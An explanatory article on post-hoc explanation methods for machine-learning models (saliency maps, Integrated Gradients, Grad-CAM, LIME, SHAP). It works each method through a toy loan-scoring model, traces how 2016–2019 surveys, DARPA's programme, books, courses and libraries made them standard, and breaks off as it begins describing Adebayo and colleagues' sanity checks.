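# Was explainable AI written into textbooks too early? Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP and their critics

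## What do saliency maps, LIME and SHAP compute?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained model produced a particular output. Its best-known methods take one prediction at a time and score each part of the input for its role in that prediction. The scores can form a heat map over the pixels of a photograph, or a column of numbers beside the entries in a loan application, such as income and past defaults. Between about 2016 and 2020, surveys, textbooks, courses and a US government programme presented a small group of these methods as the standard ways to explain a prediction, while other researchers were already publishing tests of them. The methods calculate quite different things, and much of the later argument depends on those differences.

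### Black boxes and two ways around them

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a row of facts about a loan applicant, and returns a score for each of several classes ("gazelle", "spoon", "will repay"). Engineers choose the function's general form, which contains numbers called weights, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples. The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A person can read every weight in such a network and still not know why one picture scored high as a gazelle. A model whose workings people cannot follow is called a black box. The model may be too complex to follow, or its owner may keep it secret, as when a lender declines to show its formula.

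One way around the problem is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. The other is to keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of a prediction that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) write in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that post-hoc methods are appealing because they work with any model, so users do not have to give up accuracy. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are all post-hoc explanations. They are also all attributions, which give one score per input feature.

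A very small model helps to keep them apart. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

```
g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂) / 2
```

where x₁ is 1 for an applicant with a steady income and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for a clean repayment record and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common. An applicant with both scores 1, an applicant with one of them scores 1/2, an applicant with neither scores 0, and the average score is 1/2. The applicant who wants an explanation is (1,1).

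Nobody needs a post-hoc method to explain g. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But because readers can see all of g, they can check what each method returns against what the model does.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over the pixels. The simplest kind starts from an observation about linear models. If a score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of a pixel's weight measures how much that pixel matters. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to any one image a weighted sum approximates it, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score. So, writing f for the score the model gives to the class in question, the **gradient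 map** is

```
Mᵢ(x) = ∂f/∂xᵢ      (one number for each pixel i)
```

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative, and for colour images the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The calculation needs a single pass of backpropagation, the procedure used in training to find derivatives by working backwards through a network's layers. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had already defined the explanation of a classifier's decision as the local gradient of its class probability.

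Both derivatives of the loan score are 1/2, so a small increase in x₁ raises the score by half that amount. Steady income is either 0 or 1 here, so a small increase can't actually occur, but this doesn't matter because g is linear. The gradient is the same for all four kinds of applicant, including the one with neither income nor record.

**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

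```
xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ
```

In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of input and gradient as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) say in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who work with linear models similarly inspect coefficient times feature value when they debug a prediction. For the applicant (1,1), the product is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 for each feature, the same as the gradient. For an applicant without a steady income, (0,1), the gradient is still 1/2 for both features, but the product is 1/2 for the record and 0 for income, because a feature with value 0 always scores 0.

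Sundararajan and colleagues proposed **Integrated Gradients** to deal with a difficulty called saturation. Take a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is 0. A gradient map would therefore give x no score at all, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Their remedy is to pick a baseline b that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually a black one), walk in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and add up the gradients met on the way:

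```
IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point b + α(x − b) ] dα
```

In the one-input example with b = 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the walk and 0 along the second half. The average is 1/2, and 2 × 1/2 = 1, so x gets credit for the whole change. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. They found that between 20 and 300 points were usually enough, and advised developers to check the total against f(x) − f(b).

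For the loan score with baseline (0,0), the derivative with respect to each feature is 1/2 all along the line, so each feature gets (1 − 0) × 1/2 = 1/2. The two scores add up to 1, which is g(1,1) − g(0,0).

**Guided Backpropagation** changes the way the gradient travels. Most image networks consist of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and then applies the function max(0, value), known as a ReLU. A unit with a negative sum outputs 0 and is inactive. When ordinary backpropagation passes back through a ReLU, it lets the gradient through if the unit was active and blocks it otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition:

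```
ordinary:  pass R back if the unit was active, otherwise pass 0
guided:    pass R back if the unit was active and R > 0, otherwise pass 0
```

Here R is the gradient arriving from the layer above. If three units have sums of 2, −1 and 3, and the arriving gradients are 0.4, 1.1 and −0.5, the ordinary rule sends back 0.4, 0 and −0.5, while the guided rule sends back 0.4, 0 and 0. The −0.5 belongs to a unit that lowers the activation under study. The guided rule drops such negative values at every layer, so the values that reach the pixels are no longer the derivative of any particular quantity. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

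**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern appears. In two standard networks of the time, VGG and AlexNet, the grids measured 14 by 14. Grad-CAM first gives each grid Aₖ a weight, by averaging the derivative of the class score over all the grid's cells. It then adds the grids together with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

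```
αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j)
L(i, j) = max( 0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j) )
```

Suppose one grid responds to stripes and has weight 0.8 for the class "tiger cat", and another responds to grass and has weight −0.3. A cell with a stripe response of 2 and a grass response of 1 gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. A cell with a stripe response of 0 and a grass response of 3 gets −0.9, which becomes 0 because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that count in favour of the class. Software then stretches the 14 by 14 result over the photograph.

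A grid that coarse can show where the cat is but not its stripes. To add fine detail, **Guided Grad-CAM** multiplies the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map of the same image.

**SmoothGrad** is an add-on for any of the gradient-based methods. Raw gradient maps tend to look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about over distances too small for a person to see. They plotted the derivative for a single pixel while moving between two images that look identical to the eye, and it did swing widely. So they add random noise to the image n times, compute a map M each time, and average:

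```
SG(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise),   with noise drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)
```

They recommend a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples.

For the loan score, SmoothGrad averages many copies of 1/2 and gets 1/2. Guided Backpropagation needs ReLU units and Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, so neither applies to g, which has neither component. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) likewise treats the two methods as undefined for a linear model.

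### LIME

All the methods so far need access to the inside of a network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which only needs to feed inputs to a model and read its scores. It therefore applies equally to a neural network, a random forest or a competitor's secret formula. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one input, and presents the simple model as the explanation.

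1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. For a text these are words. For an image they are "superpixels", contiguous patches of similar colour.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. In a text the words disappear; in an image the patches turn grey. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation in their simulated experiments.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the score.
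4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that a text missing two words counts for more than a text missing forty.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to the recorded scores, with a limit K on the number of parts it may use. The coefficients of this model are the explanation.

In symbols, with f for the black box and h for the simple model, LIME looks for the h that minimises

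```
Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − h(z′) )²  +  Ω(h),    where π(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )
```

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears in two forms: z is the form the black box accepts, and z′ is a string with a one for each part that is present and a zero for each part that is absent. D is a distance, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any model with more than K parts. An exact search under that rule is too slow, so they used Lasso, a standard technique, to pick the K parts and then set the coefficients by ordinary least squares.

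The framework does not specify what kind of simple model to use, what counts as a part, or how far the neighbourhood extends. The 2016 paper uses sparse linear models, though a small decision tree would also work, and describes two limitations. The presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". And if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though a user can measure how well the simple model fits the altered copies.

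For the loan applicant there are only four possible copies, and "absent" means 0. With σ = 1 and ordinary straight-line distance they look like this:

| Copy | Score from g | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), the original | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1/2 | 0.37 |
| (0,1) | 1/2 | 0.37 |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.14 |

The simple model has the form h = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂. Setting a = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 1/2 reproduces all four scores exactly, so LIME without regularisation gives 1/2 for income and 1/2 for the record. A penalty on the size of the coefficients would pull both somewhat below 1/2.

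### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered players who jointly earn a total and asked how to divide it among them. Let the players enter a room one at a time, and credit each with the amount by which the total rises on entry. The amount may depend on who is already there, so average it over every possible order of entry. The average is the player's Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the prediction as the total. With M features,

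```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ]  ×  [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the rise in the total when i is added to S.

The result depends on the value function v, which must assign a total to every incomplete set of features. A business partnership could run without one of its partners, but a classifier generally can't process an application with the income field missing. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected score when only the features in S are known. Computing it means holding those features at the applicant's values, filling in the rest from a set of reference inputs called the background data, and averaging the model's output.

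SHAP still leaves a choice of how to fill in the missing features. The 2017 paper defines the method using values that tend to occur together with the known ones. It then simplifies by assuming that features are independent, so the values can be drawn from the background data as a whole. Günther and colleagues describe this second version, the interventional value function, as the one in wide use. In the loan example, the four combinations are equally common, so income carries no information about record and the two versions agree.

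With the whole applicant population as background data, the value function comes out as follows. The middle column repeats the LIME scores for comparison.

| Features kept | Score if absent means 0 (LIME) | Average score if background data fill the gap (SHAP) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/2 |
| income only | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| record only | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The 3/4 for income alone is the average of g(1,0) = 1/2 and g(1,1) = 1, because half of all applicants have a clean record. If income enters first, it lifts the value from 1/2 to 3/4. If it enters second, it lifts the value from 3/4 to 1. Each order counts for half, so

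```
φ(income) = 1/2 × (3/4 − 1/2) + 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4
```

and the record gets 1/4 by the same sum. The starting point of 1/2, the average prediction when one knows nothing about the applicant, is the base value. Base value and scores together return the prediction: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. For linear models with independent features there is a shortcut, weight times the feature's distance from its average, which here is 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4.

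In g, the order in which features enter doesn't matter. Lundberg and Lee give an example where it does, a sickness score that is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, starting from neither, fever adds 5 if it enters first and subtracts 3 if it enters second. Fever gets the average, which is 1, and so does cough.

They justify this rule with a theorem. They consider all explanations that consist of a base value plus a sum of feature scores, as LIME's do, and require three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value and scores add up to the prediction. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. For a given way of treating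 absent features, the Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties.

The calculation is expensive, because the number of feature sets doubles with each feature; 15 features already have 32,768. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer several approximations. The one that works for any model, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with different settings: no complexity penalty, and in place of the closeness weights

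```
π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]
```

where |z′| is the number of features present. The formula gives very small and very large sets the most weight, and gives the empty and the complete set infinite weight, which forces the fitted line to pass through the base value and the actual prediction. For the loan applicant this means a line through 1/2 with neither feature and 1 with both. The slopes that also match the two values of 3/4 are 1/4 and 1/4.

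### Why the same applicant gets 1/2 and 1/4

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient's 1/2 is the rate at which the score changes as this feature changes. LIME's 1/2 and the 1/2 from Integrated Gradients compare the applicant with one who has nothing, and measure how much the score falls when the steady income is removed. SHAP's 1/4 compares the applicant with the average one. It measures how much having a steady income, rather than a typical applicant's chance of having one, lifts this person above the average score of 1/2.

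So most of the gap comes from the point of comparison, and little of it from game theory. If the background data consisted of a single applicant with (0,0), SHAP would also return 1/2 per feature. Integrated Gradients would return 1/4 per feature if its baseline were (1/2, 1/2). And if three quarters of the lender's applicants had a steady income, the applicant's SHAP score for income would drop to 1/2 × (1 − 3/4) = 1/8, with no change to the applicant or to g. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, separates methods that use only the gradient, such as the gradient map and Grad-CAM, from methods that divide up the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction. Readers have to interpret the second group with the reference in mind.

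The difference is easier to see with the applicant (0,1), who has a clean record but no steady income and scores 1/2. The gradient is 1/2 for both features, as it is for every applicant. The SHAP scores are −1/4 for income and +1/4 for the record, around the same base value of 1/2. The gradient shows how much a steady income would raise this applicant's score, while the SHAP scores show why the applicant's current score is average.

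For models more complex than g, the attributions also depend on the rule for dividing the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at the point (1,3) with a baseline of (0,0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to the point. The Shapley rule splits the change evenly, since raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0. They thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

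### What the inventors claimed

A heat map explains a model only if it is related to what the model computes. Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely an explanation reflects that computation. Selvaraju and colleagues define it as the ability to "accurately explain the function learned by the model". They expect a trade-off between faithfulness and readability, because a completely faithful explanation of a deep network would be the network itself, which nobody can read. Ribeiro and colleagues make much the same point and ask only for local fidelity, which means that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input.

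Both groups claimed to have measured faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues used models that people can already read, small decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, and trained them on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. They therefore knew which words the models had used. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average, and the paper concludes that its explanations are faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues had no known answers to check Grad-CAM against. They covered patches of an image one after another, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting map with those of the explanation methods over 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. They called Grad-CAM more faithful than all existing methods, though a correlation of 0.26 is still weak.

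Sundararajan and colleagues did not trust experiments of this kind. When a score drops after someone alters an image, the cause may be the explanation, the model, or the strangeness of the altered image, and they could not think of a test that separated these. So they argued from axioms. One, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature receives a nonzero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical scores for any two networks that give identical outputs on every input. They showed that Guided Backpropagation and several other methods violate one or the other, and that Integrated Gradients satisfies both. They also claimed that it was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable features alike. (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated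 Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms.) Lundberg and Lee drew a bolder conclusion from their theorem, that it gave a strong reason to switch every method in the class to SHAP values.

The claims for the remaining saliency methods were mostly about how the maps looked. Springenberg and colleagues reported sharper visualisations than earlier techniques, and Shrikumar and colleagues wrote that multiplying by the input improves saliency maps substantially. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more visually coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They said that no ground truth existed for a numerical test. Simonyan and colleagues did report a numerical result, using gradient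 maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their method, which used a network that had never seen a box in training, missed on 46.4% of test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on boxes.

The most ambitious claims were about people, and the evidence came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. Lundberg and Lee asked workers to divide the credit for the sickness score, and for a prize that three men had won together. Their answers matched SHAP's much more closely than those of LIME or DeepLIFT, a rival method. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers maps made for one of two objects in a photograph and asked which object it was. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. In a second study, 54 workers compared explanations from two networks that had made the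 same correct prediction, and on average rated the more accurate network as more reliable.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and the classifier in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

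## How did these methods become the standard ones?

Christoph Molnar began writing his textbook, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, in 2017 because he couldn't find an overview of the subject. By early 2020 a newcomer had several long surveys and at least three books, could take a course at Harvard, and could run LIME or SHAP with a few lines of free code. It had taken about three years to codify the field, meaning to gather its results into surveys, textbooks, courses, software and rules that newcomers take as settled. Nobody directed this, and the field's most prominent sponsor, the US military, mostly funded other methods.

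### DARPA's programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) formulated its Explainable AI programme in 2015, the year before LIME appeared. It called for proposals in 2016 and ran the programme from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes two of the intended users. One is an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's recommendations to report when it often raises false alarms. The other is an operator who needs to know when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. According to the paper, DARPA preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of its interest in the psychology of explanation.

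DARPA planned three strategies:

- Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it learns features that are easier to explain, or adds a component that generates explanations.
- Interpretable models are more structured from the start, such as lists of rules or causal models.
- Model induction leaves the black box alone, experiments with its inputs and outputs, and infers an approximate model that people can read.

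Gunning and Aha's example of model induction is the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME. So LIME's approach was part of the government's plan, but the plan put at least as much emphasis on changing the models themselves.

Eleven teams built systems. A twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on psychological theory, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, the teams tried their systems on problems they chose themselves. The second phase was to last 30 months and end with the teams delivering software toolkits.

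Most of the teams developed new methods. Charles River Analytics, for instance, switched concepts on and off inside a trained model and built a causal model of the effects, while a team at Rutgers looked for the training examples that would best teach a user how a model behaves. Saliency maps had a smaller part. The Raytheon BBN team, which included two of Grad-CAM's inventors, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, listed Grad-CAM among its techniques. Oregon State University was investigating whether saliency maps help explain a sequence of decisions.

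DARPA wanted evidence about people. Gunning and Aha grant that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but they insist that an explanation's effectiveness "must be assessed according to how its explanations aid human users". Their measures include the user's satisfaction, performance on the task, ability to predict what the system will do, and sense of when to trust it. The prediction measure tests faithfulness indirectly, since a user with a false account of a model should have trouble predicting it. Satisfaction doesn't, because people can be pleased with a false account. The list has no entry for comparing an explanation directly with what the model computes. (The results of the user studies come up later, as does a graph from the programme, marked "notional", on which the most accurate models are the least explainable.)

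DARPA probably contributed to codification mainly by drawing attention to explainable AI and giving it a stated purpose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides from the programme's first year, reproduces 14 press headlines from April to November 2017, including "Oracle quietly researching 'Explainable AI'". Later surveys adopted the programme's stated goals, in one case almost word for word. But DARPA's software can't have made LIME and SHAP standard, because the final toolkits were scheduled for 2021, years after both methods had become available as free packages.

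### What the surveys of 2018 listed

Demand also came from law and business. Many researchers read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, as granting some right to an explanation of automated decisions. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) acknowledged that legal scholars disagreed about the scope of this right, but argued that it would remain a "dead letter" without technology to explain black boxes. In the United States, lenders had to give rejected borrowers reasons, known as reason codes. A survey by Adadi and Berrada, published a month after the Guidotti survey, reported that the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian were working on AI-based scores that could supply these codes.

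Guidotti and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pisa, also saw a scientific need. Results were scattered across several research communities, they wrote, and "a systematic organization and classification of these methodologies is missing". They divided the field into four problems:

| Problem | What a solution provides |
|---|---|
| Model explanation | a readable model that imitates the whole black box |
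| Outcome explanation | the reasons for one prediction |
| Model inspection | a picture or text that shows some aspect of the black box's behaviour |
| Transparent box design | a readable model trained directly on the data, with no black box |

Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues sorted methods by the kind of explanation, black box and data. They put LIME, Grad-CAM and the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues under outcome explanation. They put Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation under model inspection, although these methods also produce scores for a single input. They admitted that some methods could go in either category.

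Their table of outcome explanation catalogues 22 methods, and its columns record whether a method works on any model, whether it alters data at random, whether its paper shows examples, and whether the code and data are public. No column records whether anyone has checked the explanations against the model. The table does help explain LIME's success. Of the 22 methods, only LIME and Anchors, a later method by the same three inventors, accepted any model and any kind of data and had public code.

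In the preprint of their survey, Guidotti and colleagues define a standard of faithfulness called fidelity, measured by how accurately a simple model reproduces the black box's outputs. If a lender's black box decides 100 applications and the simple model makes the same decision in 95 of them, the simple model's fidelity is 95%, whether or not the black box's decisions were correct.

Fidelity measures only how well a simple model's outputs match the black box's. Suppose that steady income and a clean repayment record always go together among the applicants. A simple model that uses only income would then have perfect fidelity to a black box that uses only the record, yet it would give every applicant the wrong reason. The problem is more basic for heat maps, which don't predict anything and so have no outputs to compare with the black box's. Guidotti and colleagues nevertheless count saliency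 masks as "local predictors", the readable models that their formal definition of outcome explanation requires to mimic the black box.

They also gave warnings, some of which were milder in the journal version than in the preprint. They wrote in the preprint that Grad-CAM and related methods "arbitrarily" invoke backpropagation and activations, which results in "aesthetically pleasing, heuristic explanations of image saliency". The journal version omits "arbitrarily". They also accused the field in the preprint of having "completely ignored" the need for a common formal definition of an explanation, but in the journal version they wrote only that the field had not yet given it enough importance. In both versions they called the lack of agreement on what an explanation is one of the most important open problems.

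Guidotti and colleagues objected that LIME must convert every input into ones and zeros, a format "claimed to be human interpretable". They also noted that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. In theory, they argued, methods for images and text should therefore not rely on completely random alterations, but in practice LIME does. In the journal version of their survey, they added that LIME in practice offers only linear models. They then introduced their own method, LORE, which explains a decision with a rule and with changes that would reverse it, and said it outperforms both LIME and Anchors. This is the closest they come to recommending a method.

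Details can also get lost when a survey summarizes a result. To show why black boxes are dangerous, Guidotti and colleagues collected what they called "real cases" in their survey. One is the story of a military classifier that was supposed to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from overcast ones. They presented it as fact in the preprint and added in the journal version that it might be hypothetical. Another is the wolf classifier that relied on snow. Neither version mentions that Ribeiro and colleagues made this classifier bad on purpose, so a reader could easily think LIME had uncovered an accidental flaw in a serious system.

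Guidotti and colleagues did not mention SHAP anywhere in their survey, even in the reference list, though Lundberg and Lee's paper had come out in 2017. They did include a 2010 method that also draws on game theory. In the preprint they classified it under transparent box design, but by August they had moved it to outcome explanation.

Other surveys soon followed. *Explaining Explanations* (June 2018) aimed "to set best practices, to define key concepts", and to propose criteria for standardising systems that researchers had often considered in isolation. Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (September 2018) offered "an entry point for interested researchers and practitioners". A University of Alberta web page of surveys on explainable AI includes three from 2018 and two from 2019, one of them a literature review for DARPA's programme.

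Adadi and Berrada drew on 381 papers. They separated models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc explanations, explanations of a whole model from explanations of single predictions, and methods that work on one type of model from methods that work on any. They covered gradient-based image maps, LIME and SHAP, which they called "Shapley explanations" and described as having solid theoretical support. SHAP was already getting credit for a theorem about how to divide a total before anyone outside the original team had done much to test what its scores meant in use.

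The second survey paid more attention to evaluation than the one by Guidotti and colleagues, which it criticised for concentrating on mechanisms and ignoring evaluation. It found that few researchers had tried to evaluate explanations. It described a scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim with three kinds of test: experts using the explanation in a real task, lay people doing a simpler task, and measurements without people, which are appropriate mainly once human studies have validated the type of model. It also warned that there is no theoretical guarantee that a simple surrogate, such as LIME's linear model, represents the complex model. By the autumn of 2018, a careful reader of the two surveys would have learned that evaluation was weak, but not which of the listed methods were likely to fail.

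### The survey of 2019 and the settled list

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) is the longest of these surveys. It appeared online in October 2019 and in the June 2020 volume of the journal *Information Fusion*. Its twelve authors worked at institutions in Spain and France, including the telephone company Telefónica. Its stated goals for explainable AI closely follow DARPA's: to produce more explainable models while keeping a high level of performance, and to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

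Their main division was between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. They put LIME under explanation by simplification and SHAP under feature relevance, and gave deep learning a separate classification, which covers Grad-CAM and other saliency methods. They too called for agreed ways to measure explanations. By this time LIME, SHAP and saliency maps had fixed places in the classification, as seen in the table below, which includes version 1.0 of Molnar's book for comparison.

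| Overview | Saliency methods | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues, preprint, early 2018 | Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients | yes | 2010 forerunner only |
| Guidotti and colleagues, journal, August 2018 | also gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation | yes | 2010 forerunner only |
| Adadi and Berrada, September 2018 | gradient-based maps | yes | SHAP |
| Molnar, version 1.0, February 2019 | none | yes | Shapley values, but no SHAP chapter |
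| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, October 2019 | Grad-CAM and others | yes | SHAP |

LIME is the only method that appears in every row of the table. SHAP arrived later, and whether saliency maps counted as standard depended on whether an author was writing about neural networks or tabular data.

### Books

In April 2018 the technology publisher O'Reilly published *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, a booklet by Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill. Both worked at H2O.ai, a company that sold machine learning software with explanation features. They advised working data scientists on when to use each technique, including LIME, which was much closer to recommending the techniques than listing them in a table, as a survey would. But they also told readers to test explanations, for example by using simulated data in which the important features are known in advance, or by checking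 that explanations stay stable when the data change slightly. This was more practical help with faithfulness than the long academic surveys offered.

Molnar published his book online in instalments while writing it. Version 0.5, in August 2018, added chapters on decision rules, counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction) and adversarial examples, and sections on LIME for images and on when interpretability is unnecessary. In version 0.7, in November, he added that Shapley values have the drawback of requiring independent features. The changes in version 1.0, released on 21 February 2019, were mostly proofreading and polishing.

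The first finished version covered LIME and Shapley values, alongside models that people can read directly and plots of a model's average behaviour. It had no section on interpreting neural networks, so it had no chapter on saliency maps. The second edition, of 2022, included that section and a chapter on SHAP itself. The charge that textbooks codified saliency maps too early therefore doesn't fit the first version of the best-known one. It fits LIME and Shapley values better, though Molnar listed their disadvantages as well as their advantages. The independence warning concerns a real weakness, because when features are correlated, filling in "absent" ones from the background data as a whole can create applicants who could not exist.

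The book on saliency maps came later in 2019, when Springer published *Explainable AI: Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning*, a collection of research chapters rather than a textbook. Of its five editors, Andrea Vedaldi had co-written the 2013 paper on gradient maps, and Wojciech Samek, Grégoire Montavon and Klaus-Robert Müller had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that traces a network's output back to the pixels. The editors also included *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, a chapter arguing that several such methods fail a basic test.

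People who had invented explanation methods or built tools for them wrote much of this early literature. Guidotti and colleagues had developed LORE, Hall and Gill worked for a company that made such software, and Molnar had written iml, an R package that implements many of the methods in his book. The field was only three years old, and few other people knew the material well enough to write about it. The people describing the methods therefore often had a reason to want them used, and they deserve more credit for the warnings they included.

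### Courses and software

The first courses taught explainability either as a set of tools or as an open research area. In 2018 the data science website Kaggle released a free short course, *Machine Learning Explainability*, which taught a few techniques, ending with the most advanced, SHAP values. Its exercises let learners run the code on example data. In the autumn of 2019 Himabindu Lakkaraju taught a graduate course on interpretability and explainability at Harvard, in which students read and discussed research papers.

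The tools had been available from early on. Ribeiro and colleagues released LIME's code with their paper in 2016, and Lundberg maintained a Python package for SHAP. In 2018 Lundberg's group added a fast algorithm for models built from many decision trees, which companies commonly use on tables of customer data. It made Shapley values much faster to calculate for the kind of model that lenders and insurers wanted to explain, and it may have done more to spread SHAP than any survey did.

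Larger companies then bundled the methods into libraries. Microsoft's InterpretML, released in 2019, included LIME and SHAP alongside inherently interpretable models, so users could try both approaches on the same data. Facebook's Captum, released that October, brought Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods to users of PyTorch, a popular system for building neural networks. Developers using libraries like these could produce an attribution without having read any of the surveys or their warnings.

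## Do saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

In 2018, developers had little way to judge a new heat map except by looking at it. If the bright pixels covered the bird in a photograph, the explanation seemed right. But an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, also outlines the bird, and it uses neither a model nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain, compared the output of an edge detector with saliency maps of the same photographs and found some of them strikingly similar. They concluded that visual inspection is a poor guide and proposed two sanity checks, which are tests that any usable explanation method must pass.

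### The parameter test and the label test

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. The parameter test replaces the weights with random numbers, recomputes the saliency map for the same image, and compares the new map with the original. If the two maps match, the original did not depend on what the network had learned.

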